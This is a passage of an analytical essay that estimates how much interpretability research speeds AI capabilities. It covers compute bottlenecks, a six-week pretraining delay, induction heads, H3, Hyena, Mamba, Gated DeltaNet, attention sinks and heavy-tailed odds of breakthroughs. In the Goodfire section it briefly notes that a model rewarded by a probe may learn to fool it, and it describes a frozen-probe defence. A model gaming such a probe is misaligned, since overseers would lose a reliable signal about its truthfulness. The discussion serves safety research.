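| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 9 | 6 |
| MIRI, high end | 60× | 9 | 6 |

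Growth in compute reduces the figures from the speed formula in the same way. If efficiency grows tenfold, about 60% of total progress comes from algorithms, so 1.8 days of research progress bring a given capability about 1.1 days closer.

A 10% gain is also harder to achieve than it may sound. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries shortened language-model training by 1%. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, that saving equals about a day and a half of progress.

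The size of an improvement can depend on how much compute is used to train the model, which these conversions ignore. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer at different scales with the LSTM, one of the designs it replaced. Ho reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many. At the scale of leading models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale), and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the rest.

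The gain from a finding can depend on scale, so a 10% gain on a small research model could become far more than 10% at a frontier lab, or nothing. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. This dependence on scale also means that the measured rate of progress partly reflects labs running old ideas on more chips. If compute stopped growing, new ideas alone might raise efficiency much more slowly than tenfold a year, and a 10% gain would then equal more days of progress.

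### When experiments need chips

So far *L* has been the only input to research. Whitfill and Wu add research compute, *K*, to the production function:

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^*φ* *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*.

*F* combines compute and labour into a single measure of effort. Its most important property is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other. If the elasticity is above 1, a lab short of compute can keep accelerating by adding researchers. If it is below 1, researchers without enough compute eventually run out of useful things to do, and at 0 each experiment needs a fixed amount of both.

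Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how strongly the labs shifted towards using more compute per employee as chips became much cheaper relative to salaries. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A frontier lab's models keep growing, so if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as those models, each experiment gets more expensive even as chips get cheaper. In this version the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

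These answers are hard to choose between. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the version with experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. But if the raw-compute version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed its result, and it did. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still described the evidence as inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much progress they would make with twice as much of each.

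*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues for an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. If compute and labour have equal weight in *F*, an elasticity of 0.83 means that unlimited researchers using today's chips could make progress about 32 times faster than now. At 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, the maximum is about six times. Forethought finds this maximum implausibly low for AI. Researchers with unlimited time could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early, whereas a washing-machine factory has no real equivalent of these savings.

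Forethought also disputes the idea that only near-frontier experiments matter. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it didn't. I find this fairly persuasive against an elasticity of 0, but it does little to establish whether the true value is 0.8 or 2.

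*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves out labour and assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, partly to keep the model simple. On that assumption, interpretability researchers who only act as extra capabilities researchers contribute nothing to algorithmic progress.

For a spillover of about 1%, how much one more researcher helps now matters more than the maximum speed, and a lab's spending gives a rough guide to it. If another dollar produced more progress on chips than on staff, a lab that divides its budget sensibly would move money into chips until the difference disappeared. Each input's share of spending would then equal its share of the effect on research effort. Whitfill, citing the news site The Information, puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so labour's share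 was about 41%. That lowers the exponent on labour from 0.5 to about 0.2, and the gain for *σ* = 1 from 1.8 days a year to 0.7.

Labour's share may be even smaller. Denain and Wu give a higher figure for OpenAI's research compute in the same year, about $4.5 billion without the final training runs. With that figure, labour's share would be 13% and the gain would be a quarter of a day.

### Insights that save experiments

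Compute bottlenecks strengthen the size argument if spillover works like extra staff, but weaken it if interpretability helps labs get more out of each experiment. For example, the faster iteration that Hobbhahn and Chan described could come from a tool that lets engineers stop a failing training run early and give its chips to another run. If the tool let a lab learn as much as before from 10% fewer experiments, the lab would in effect have 11% more research compute. The next table compares this gain with the ordinary spillover from *σ* = 1, keeping *r* at 0.01 and *λ* at 0.5.

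| What limits research | Days gained per year from spillover that acts as 1% more researchers | Days gained per year from needing 10% fewer experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the number of researchers | 1.8 | 0 |
| Both, in proportion to OpenAI's reported 2024 spending | 0.7 | 11 |
| Only compute | 0 | 20 |

Skipping an experiment makes room for another when every chip is busy and researchers are waiting for results, but it has no value when a lab has more chips than its staff can use. The 20 days in the bottom row of the table would correspond to a *σ* of about 11 if only researchers mattered. The table shows only what saving experiments on this scale would be worth, and we would have to look at the record to know whether interpretability has ever done it.

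Understanding could save more compute if it told researchers which small experiments to trust. Whitfill and Wu model this with a factor for how well a lab can extrapolate. A lab that can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. If an insight let labs halve the size of the experiments they need, they could run twice as many. If compute were the only limit, research would then go 41% faster, equivalent to 151 extra days a year.

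Replacing large experiments with small ones may also be very difficult. The AI researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were uncertain how far this can go, since some algorithms work at large scales but not at small ones. Interpretability could conceivably explain why a particular algorithm behaves this way. The researchers also listed better experiment design and the removal of subtle bugs as possible ways to save compute. For small experiments, though, the main constraint tends to be the time researchers spend writing code, so saving compute there would help less.

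### The effect of a six-week delay

A recent delay at Anthropic gives some sense of scale. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

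The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect can be this much shorter than the delay because Anthropic didn't stop its research. Its staff and agents can keep looking for better algorithms during the delay, and the postponed training run can use whatever they find.

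The group forecasts a larger effect from waiting periods, during which a lab may not use a new model to improve the next one. A 14-day wait for each new model, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for the first and 3.5 to 5 months for the second. The waits slow research because the lab has to do it without its most productive models.

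The 2 to 3 days from the pretraining delay are close to the speed formula's result for a year of spillover at *σ* = 1, although the delay affects one company and the formula describes the whole field. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, a finding that made training 1.6% more efficient would also equal about two and a half days of algorithmic progress.

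## What capabilities research has taken from interpretability so far

With *r* at 1/100, the published record supports a spillover rate *σ* between 0 and about 2. Most of the evidence concerns one discovery, induction heads. Designers of alternatives to the transformer cited it within a year, and some ideas from the same line of work reached large models in 2025. At almost every step from the discovery to those models, it is doubtful how much credit interpretability deserves.

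### Induction heads and H3

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads move information from one token to another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how an induction head works with a head in an earlier layer to continue a repeated pattern. The earlier head stores in each token a record of the token before it. When a token A reappears, the induction head uses these records to find the token B that followed A earlier, and copies B into the prediction.

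The rule works for any A and B, even a pair that never appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore suspected that induction heads, or fuzzier versions of them, produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from the text it is given. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads in more than 50,000 tests. In models with more than one layer, induction heads and most of the in-context learning ability appeared during the same short period early in training. They considered the evidence strong for small models but mainly correlational for large ones.

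Later experiments support the earlier claims about induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance at learning artificial sequences when all their induction heads were switched off. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simplified transformer, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the text's length.

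The H3 architecture came out of an attempt to explain why state space models were worse than transformers at language. A state space model can read text one token at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A transformer's attention compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes about four times the computation. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of model on two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues' account of in-context learning as their reason for choosing them.

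In the induction head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end. The model has to produce the token that came after the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then a single letter, and has to give the number paired with it.

| Two-layer model | Induction head task (%) | Associative recall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
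| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing state space models (Gated State Spaces and S4D in the table) could not remember which token came after a particular event or compare tokens in different places. They designed H3 to do both. One part of an H3 layer holds the last few tokens, and another can keep a token in memory for the rest of the text. Multiplying their outputs by other signals from the input lets the layer check whether two tokens match.

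No other case leads so directly from an interpretability finding to a new design. Even so, associative recall didn't originate in interpretability. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it, and the idea goes back to research on associative memory in 1969. Olsson and colleagues gave them a reason to think that this ability mattered in language models.

Fu and colleagues compared models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text by their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). The transformer scored 20.6, H3 21.0 and Gated State Spaces 24.0. They also built hybrids that kept two attention layers. The H3 hybrid scored 19.6 and the Gated State Spaces hybrid 19.8, both better than the transformer. With the two attention layers, H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces, which had failed the recall tasks, shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2.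 Most of the H3 hybrid's lead over the transformer therefore did not depend on induction heads.

The H3 hybrid also did well at larger sizes. With 2.7 billion parameters, it averaged 56.8% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 55.5% for the better of two transformers. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. That speed comes from the running summary, which state space models had before anyone tested them on the recall tasks.

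### Hyena and a stronger baseline

Hyena followed in February 2023. It replaces attention with long convolutions and multiplications. The convolutions mix tokens using weights that depend on the distance between them, and the multiplications let the input control the result. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) describes its test tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. A post from later that year, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, quotes an acknowledgement that the work "would not have been possible without" several things, including research on how transformers work internally.

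Poli and colleagues also found that architectures ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on real text. If this held in general, researchers could screen designs on tiny tasks and skip many expensive training runs, which could be a bigger contribution than Hyena.

Hyena's headline result was that it matched a transformer while using 20% less training compute. Both models had 355 million parameters and were trained on 15 billion tokens. Hyena needed 3.93 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and the transformer 4.77 × 10¹⁹, a saving of about 18%, with perplexities of 9.2 and 9.1 respectively. There was almost no saving at the smaller size that Poli and colleagues tested. Hyena's layers were also 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but slower on texts of less than about 4,000.

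In December 2023, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues), which Poli co-authored, compared the same kinds of architecture with a transformer that had a more modern design and training recipe. After 10 billion tokens of training at about 360 million parameters, the transformer's perplexity was 9.44, Hyena's 10.07 and H3's 10.38. Hyena still used about a fifth less compute, but it no longer matched the transformer.

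Arora and colleagues traced most of the gap to recall. They picked out tokens that completed a word pair seen earlier in the text, such as a surname that had already appeared after the same first name, and left out pairs that were common in the training data. The tokens they selected were 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

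This was surprising because Hyena and H3 had been nearly perfect at artificial recall. The artificial tasks had one question per text and a small vocabulary, while real text often requires several recalls at varying distances. Interpretability research had pointed to an ability that matters, but the tests built around it were too easy. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test with several questions per text. They also closed 97.4% of the gap by adding a little attention, only where a text repeats itself.

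### From recall tests to models in use

Mamba, another design from December 2023, is a state space model that can select what to remember based on the current token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, say they built on intuition from two artificial tasks, the induction head task and selective copying. Selective copying is adapted from a 2016 task with no particular connection to interpretability. They also relate Mamba's mechanism to the gates in older recurrent networks. Their 3-billion-parameter model did as well as transformers twice its size, and a smaller one solved the induction head task on texts of over a million tokens. However, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs more context than a transformer to recognise repeated patterns.

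Tri Dao worked on H3, Hyena and Mamba. The three are therefore weaker evidence of wide influence than three unconnected groups would be.

By late 2024, a different mechanism was gaining ground. Linear attention stores associations between tokens in a memory of fixed size, and when there are too many of them they blur together. The delta rule reduces this by erasing the old value for a key before writing a new one. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a gate that can also clear the whole memory:

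*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁(*I* − *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + *β*ₜ*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ.

*S* is the memory, *k* is the key and *v* is the value to store under it. *I* is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the memory unchanged. *β* sets how much of the old value to replace, and *α* sets how much of the memory to keep. When *α* and *β* are both 1, the model overwrites one entry completely and leaves unrelated entries unchanged.

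Neither the delta rule nor the gating in Gated DeltaNet comes from interpretability. The delta rule dates from 1960, and other researchers had put it into linear attention by 2021, before the induction heads paper. Gates of this kind have been standard in recurrent networks since at least 2000. Yang and colleagues do cite *Zoology* for the finding that linear models are worse than transformers at recall, and they use recall tests to compare designs. On six such tests with real documents, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, Mamba's successor 29.8% and a transformer 37.0%. A hybrid of Gated DeltaNet, Mamba's successor and attention over nearby tokens reached 40.1%.

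There are also personal links. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024), which made the delta rule practical at larger scale, acknowledges Simran Arora, the lead author of *Zoology*, for discussions and Michael Poli, the lead author of *Hyena Hierarchy*, for sharing benchmark results.

The Chinese company Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of the layers of Qwen3-Next, a language model from September 2025, and kept full attention in the rest. A month later, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi Linear, which uses a refined version called Kimi Delta Attention. Songlin Yang, first author of *Gated Delta Networks*, also co-wrote the Kimi Linear paper. Research on these mechanisms has continued with *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026), which lets the memory erase in one place and write in another, and *Complex KDA* (2026), on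 what Kimi Delta Attention can compute.

| Work | Date | Connection to interpretability | Older or separate sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H3 | December 2022 | Olsson and colleagues' account motivated the two test tasks | Associative recall; state space models; linear attention |
| Hyena | February 2023 | Tasks "grounded in" mechanistic interpretability | H3; long convolutions |
| *Zoology* | December 2023 | Cites interpretability on why recall matters | Research on associative memory since 1969 |
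| Mamba | December 2023 | Induction head task was one of two motivating examples | Selective copying; gates |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Indirect, through *Zoology*'s evidence on recall | Delta rule (1960) and its use in linear attention (2021) |

The connection to interpretability weakens as designs get closer to the models people use. H3 drew most clearly on interpretability, but Arora and colleagues found that it performed well below the transformer. Gated DeltaNet has been used in large models, but its developers don't mention any contribution from interpretability to its mechanism. The lasting influence was the habit of judging a new architecture by how well it recalls information, which work on induction heads made more popular.

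### Attention sinks and outliers

Each attention head divides its attention among the tokens in shares that add up to 1. Even when no token is useful to a head, its attention has to go somewhere, and many heads put most of it on the first token of the text, which is called an attention sink. Researchers who reported this pattern in 2023 wanted to save memory by keeping only the most recent text, but the model's predictions collapsed once the first token dropped out. Keeping the first few tokens in memory as well fixed this.

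Transformers also produce a few activations (the numbers that pass between layers) that are far larger than the rest. These outliers tend to appear on the same tokens as attention sinks, and they make models harder to compress. Suppose a developer stores each activation as a whole number from −127 to 127. If most activations lie between −1 and 1 but one is 1,000, each step must cover about 8 units, so all the activations between −1 and 1 round to zero.

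Newer models are designed to deal with sinks directly. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025, each head has a learned number that takes up part of its attention, so the shares for actual tokens can add up to less than 1. Alibaba's researchers added a gate after attention that can shrink a head's output almost to nothing. They found that it improved performance and largely removed the sinks, and Qwen3-Next uses it in its full-attention layers. But they found the gate by testing many variants, and analysed the sinks to explain why this one worked best, so the study of the network's internals came partly after the improvement.

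In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts argues that the study of sinks and outliers is interpretability work, even when researchers rely on intuition and loose experiments, and that it has led to numerous fundamental improvements. He applies the same reasoning to positional encodings, which give a transformer each token's position in the text. Researchers studied what transformers had learned from the original encodings, found the encodings' limits and replaced them with versions that helped make it possible to process very long texts.

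If interpretability means explaining behaviour by examining internal computations, Potts is right about attention sinks. But under that definition, everyone who does such work counts as an interpretability researcher. Suppose 100 people work in the interpretability field and each contributes half as much to capabilities as an average capabilities researcher. Adding 400 engineers who analyse networks in order to improve them, and who contribute the average amount, raises interpretability's total contribution from the equivalent of 50 average capabilities researchers to 450. Both *r* and *σ* go up. But the original 100 people still contribute the equivalent of 50, and people in AI safety are worried about spillover from their work.

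### Using interpretability to train models

The company Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what models learn. The main reason to expect a low *σ* was that interpretability researchers aren't trying to improve performance, and that reason doesn't apply to Goodfire.

The company's clearest example is an attempt to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each answer and adjusts its parameters to earn higher ones. The score is easy to calculate for a maths problem with a known answer but much harder for a page of factual claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, take the score from a model's internal features, such as those that track whether a statement is factual. Their method has four parts:

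1. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, picks out claims that the model may have made up.
2. The model learns to step in and correct a claim when it is unsure that the claim is true.
3. Internal features provide the reward for these corrections.
4. The same features guide extra computation when the model answers a question, for example by helping to choose among several attempts.

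A model rewarded for satisfying a probe may learn to fool it. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* explains that the probe therefore reads a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change. The company says the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The probe could also still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself, which surprised the researchers.

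This is probably the best example of interpretability directly improving a language model, but the improvement is hard to express as a time shift. A model that withdraws doubtful claims is more useful and easier to sell, but it doesn't necessarily know more or reason better, and it doesn't make the next model cheaper to train. So the effect on *σ* could be close to zero if progress means training efficiency, and considerably higher if it means commercial value.

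Goodfire's longer-term plans could affect efficiency much more. The essay describes a model that gets better at maths after training on solutions written in the style of a pirate, but also starts to talk like one. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to break the training update down into labelled features, and wants to let developers keep the maths and discard the pirate style. It expects such methods to need less data and to produce dramatically more improvement for the same computing power. It calls the pirate case a toy example that other methods could handle, and says that its current techniques work mostly on fairly simple behaviours.

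More recent work listed on Goodfire's research page includes a method for predicting rare failures with a thirtieth of the usual test runs (May 2026) and one for predicting what a model will learn from a dataset before training on it (June 2026). Both could reduce the number of experiments needed. So far they show that the company is working on this kind of spillover, but not how much the larger labs have gained from it.

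### What sceptics said and what happened next

In 2023 a sceptic, apparently the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, challenged others to name one substantial state-of-the-art advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. He thought the field's effect on capabilities was practically zero. Someone suggested Hyena, provided it performed as described in its paper. Later that year, *Zoology* showed that it didn't, so Hyena failed to meet the challenge.

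Potts gives an older and better example. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a vision network was responding to, and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, the leading image-recognition benchmark of the time. This seems to meet the challenge, although one success from 2013 doesn't make the average contribution large.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argues that H3 and Hyena probably won't bring advanced AI much closer and that architectures of this type are unlikely to become the state of the art, but it treats them as a reason to take the risks of publishing more seriously. Lawrence Chan wrote in the comments that he didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction. He knew of other papers that credited interpretability with a capability advance, but of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art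 model or kept its advantage at larger scale. He acknowledged that a single lasting success could have a very large impact.

H3 and Hyena turned out much as Chan expected. His broader claim is weaker than it was in 2023, because linear-attention hybrids now work in large models and their designers used recall tests partly influenced by interpretability. He explained the poor record with the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. When someone asked for exceptions, the reply listed skip connections, layer normalisation and better positional encodings. Potts counts the positional encodings as a product of interpretability in the broad sense. Whether anything from interpretability has survived scaling therefore depends partly on how broadly one defines interpretability.

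Another commenter wrote in late 2024 that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities, meaning one that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The three best candidates since then are the hybrids of 2025, the fixes for attention sinks, and Goodfire's reward method. The hybrids rely on older mechanisms, engineers working on performance produced most of the fixes, and the reward method is recent. The claim still looks right for contributions that are both major and counterfactual, but it doesn't rule out a modest contribution, or a larger one that capabilities researchers would have made anyway.

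Published papers could understate or overstate what capabilities research has taken from interpretability. Labs keep many of their methods secret, so an interpretability finding could have saved one of them a great deal of compute without outsiders knowing. But citations are easy to add, and a researcher who has already settled on a design may mention induction heads because they make a good explanation for it.

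### Influence that leaves no citation

Someone replying to the late 2024 comment argued that looking for specific inventions misses most of the effect. They gave the example of Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the induction heads paper and whose explanations of neural networks have shaped how many people in machine learning think. They compared his influence to that of *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook that many good researchers learned from. The book has presumably made a difference, even though nobody can point to an AI model that exists because of it.

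The original commenter doubted that these intuitions had helped much with capabilities and thought the most important intuitions came from elsewhere. They asked for an example of interpretability work that had strongly affected how people think about capabilities. The next reply was about how companies invest for the long term and didn't include an example.

The vocabulary of interpretability has clearly reached people who design new model architectures. Gu and Dao treat induction heads as a standard test of a language model, and Poli and colleagues call their tests "mechanistic design" benchmarks. This is some evidence for the diffuse view, but it doesn't establish that these researchers designed better models as a result.

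The effect could also be too small to notice and still matter to the estimate. If *r* is 1/100, a 1% gain in every capabilities researcher's productivity would add 1 to *σ*, and no researcher could tell from personal experience whether explanatory writing had produced such a gain.

### A range for the spillover rate

One way to estimate *σ* is to work out how much more efficient interpretability would have had to make AI training for each value to be true. Ho's best guess was that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, or 100,000-fold over the five years from 2022 to 2026. If *r* is 1/100 and *σ* is 1, interpretability accounts for just under 1% of that progress. On a logarithmic scale, 1% of a 100,000-fold improvement is a gain of about 12%. The last column uses the slower estimate, in which efficiency doubles every eight months.

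| *σ* | Interpretability's share of progress | Five-year efficiency gain from interpretability (tenfold growth a year) | The same (doubling every eight months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 12% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 40% | 16% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 185% | 60% |

Hyena's 18% saving in compute equals a 21% gain in efficiency. *σ* would be between 1.7 and 3.9 if every leading model had benefited from Hyena and interpretability deserved all the credit, but neither is true. With a tenth of the credit, *σ* would be 0.2 to 0.4, and even that range assumes a saving that disappeared when Hyena was compared with a better transformer.

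The later hybrids may be worth more. If we generously assume that they doubled the efficiency of every leading model, and that interpretability deserves a tenth of the credit for making recall a target, *σ* is 0.6 to 1.4. Adding some diffuse influence could bring the total to about 2. Someone who thinks that researchers would have focused on recall anyway, and that explanatory writing made no difference, can reasonably put *σ* at zero. A value below 1 seems most likely, because each of the larger estimates needs several favourable assumptions to hold at once.

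A *σ* of 10 would require interpretability to have made training 1.6 to 2.8 times as efficient, and no published result comes close. If *r* was 1/400, *σ* would be four times as high for each of these gains, but interpretability's share of progress would be the same. Even at the top of the range, with *σ* at 2 and *r* at 1/100, that share is only about 2%. With *λ* at 0.5, the speed formula converts this to 3.6 days a year, if the rate so far continues.

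## Whether one insight can outweigh a difference in size

A single insight can matter more than the number of researchers, as the transformer did. This is the main reply to the size argument. A field that depends on rare successes can go for years without one, so a *σ* below 1 since 2022 doesn't rule out a large contribution later. But capabilities research also produces rare insights, and it has about 100 times as many researchers. The reply therefore defeats the size argument only if interpretability's share of the biggest insights is much larger than its share of the researchers.

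### The odds of making the largest find

The Pareto distribution is a common model for values that are mostly small but occasionally enormous. If *m* is the smallest possible value, the probability that a finding is worth more than *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^*α*.

The exponent *α* is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. As long as *α* is above 1, the most valuable fraction *p* of findings account for a share *p*^(1 − 1/*α*) of the total value. At an index of 1.2, the top 1% account for 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%. The mean value is then six times the minimum, and 88% of findings fall below the mean. The 1.2 is illustrative, not measured from AI research.

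Suppose both fields draw their findings from this distribution, and interpretability makes 1% of the draws. Every draw is equally likely to be the largest, so interpretability has a 1% chance of making the largest finding. Its expected share of the total value is also 1%. This holds for any tail index, so heavy tails make interpretability's share harder to predict but not larger on average.

Now suppose interpretability's findings are typically ten times as valuable as capabilities findings. Multiplying every value by 10 makes a finding 10^*α* times as likely to pass any high threshold, or about 16 times as likely when the index *α* is 1.2. Each interpretability draw then counts as 16 capabilities draws, so the chance that interpretability produces the largest find is 16 / (16 + 99), or about 14%.

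To have an even chance of making the largest find, interpretability research would need findings 46 times as valuable as the larger field's. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that the typical best of *K* draws grows in proportion to *K*^(1/*α*). A field that makes 100 times as many draws can therefore expect its best find to be about 46 times as large.

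| Tail index | Share of total value from the top 1% of findings | Interpretability's chance of the largest find if its findings are 10 times as valuable | How many times as valuable they must be for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 80% | 10% | 80 |
| 1.2 | 46% | 14% | 46 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 24% | 21 |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 5% | 91% | 5 |

A heavier tail in the value of findings helps the larger field, though people who appeal to rare insights tend to assume the opposite. The best of the larger field's many findings is then far more valuable than its typical one. If the tail is thin, the best isn't much better than the typical one, so a smaller field whose findings are typically worth ten times as much can still produce the most valuable finding, even when the larger field has a hundred times as many.

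Interpretability would do better if the value of its findings had a heavier tail than that of capabilities findings. Suppose capabilities researchers make 100,000 findings with an index of 2, while interpretability researchers make 1,000 with an index of 1.2 and the same minimum. Each field can expect one finding worth more than 316 times the minimum, and interpretability has slightly better than even odds of making the largest. The median findings would still be similar, at 1.4 times the minimum for capabilities and 1.8 for interpretability. The two fields could therefore look alike in an ordinary year, even though *σ* would be a seriously misleading measure of which will have the next big idea. Anyone who thinks a rare insight can overcome the size ratio has to believe either that interpretability has a heavier tail like this or that its findings are generally far more valuable.

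Heavy tails also mean that the record so far may understate *σ*. A field with 100 findings has a 37% chance of having none from the top 1%. If it has none, and the index is 1.2, we should expect the average value of its findings to be 54% of the long-run average. Correcting for this would raise a *σ* of 0.5 to about 1. At an index of 1.05, it would raise *σ* about fivefold.

### How concentrated algorithmic progress has been

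There is good evidence that a few innovations account for much of the progress in language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments that changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the components had improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, and a handful by nearly 2 or slightly more. The gains also overlapped, so the combined changes improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

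The researchers then compared designs at several sizes and extrapolated to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. That matches the trend for notable models in 2023 but is far below that year's largest runs. They estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from balancing model size and training data better, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they counted. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total.

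That is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks better data may explain much of the progress instead. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by training small models on every combination of seven published recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the data work was collecting more web pages and filtering them better, which suits a large workforce.

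The two results are compatible because Patel and Han's period, 2019 to 2025, begins after the transformer was introduced. Over those years, the published recipes improved by a factor of only 1.24 a year. Patel and Han add that compute savings are probably the wrong measure of the work on models, which mainly let developers train at larger scales without the process breaking down.

The gains were also concentrated when an AI agent did the research. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that improved a design's accuracy on CIFAR-10, an image-recognition benchmark, by 27 percentage points. About four-fifths of that gain came from the first change the agent accepted. However, this change added a feedforward sublayer, already a standard part of transformers. A search that starts from a weak design can make a large early gain without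 any new insight.

Part of a large insight's value can come from the size of the field that uses it. The transformer's 352-fold advantage, for example, depended on companies buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only if there is enough training compute to use them. This dependence on scale also makes important ideas hard to recognise, because an interpretability researcher with a small budget could find something transformative and see only a modest improvement.

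None of the largest gains since 2017 came from interpretability. Google researchers invented the transformer, and DeepMind researchers found a better balance between model size and training data by training many models of different sizes. OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that this advance was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But three cases are too few to support a strong conclusion. If interpretability had a 14% chance of producing each of them, there was still a 64% chance that it would produce none, and its real chance in 2017 was lower because the field was tiny.

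### Understanding compared with trial and error

In 2019, Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, gave a reason to expect a larger contribution from interpretability. He was replying to comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a summary of his thinking by the AI safety researcher evhub. One commenter had said that understanding a particular trained network helps with safety, while understanding why a design works well mostly helps capabilities. Olah answered that many people expect the first kind of understanding to lead to the second.

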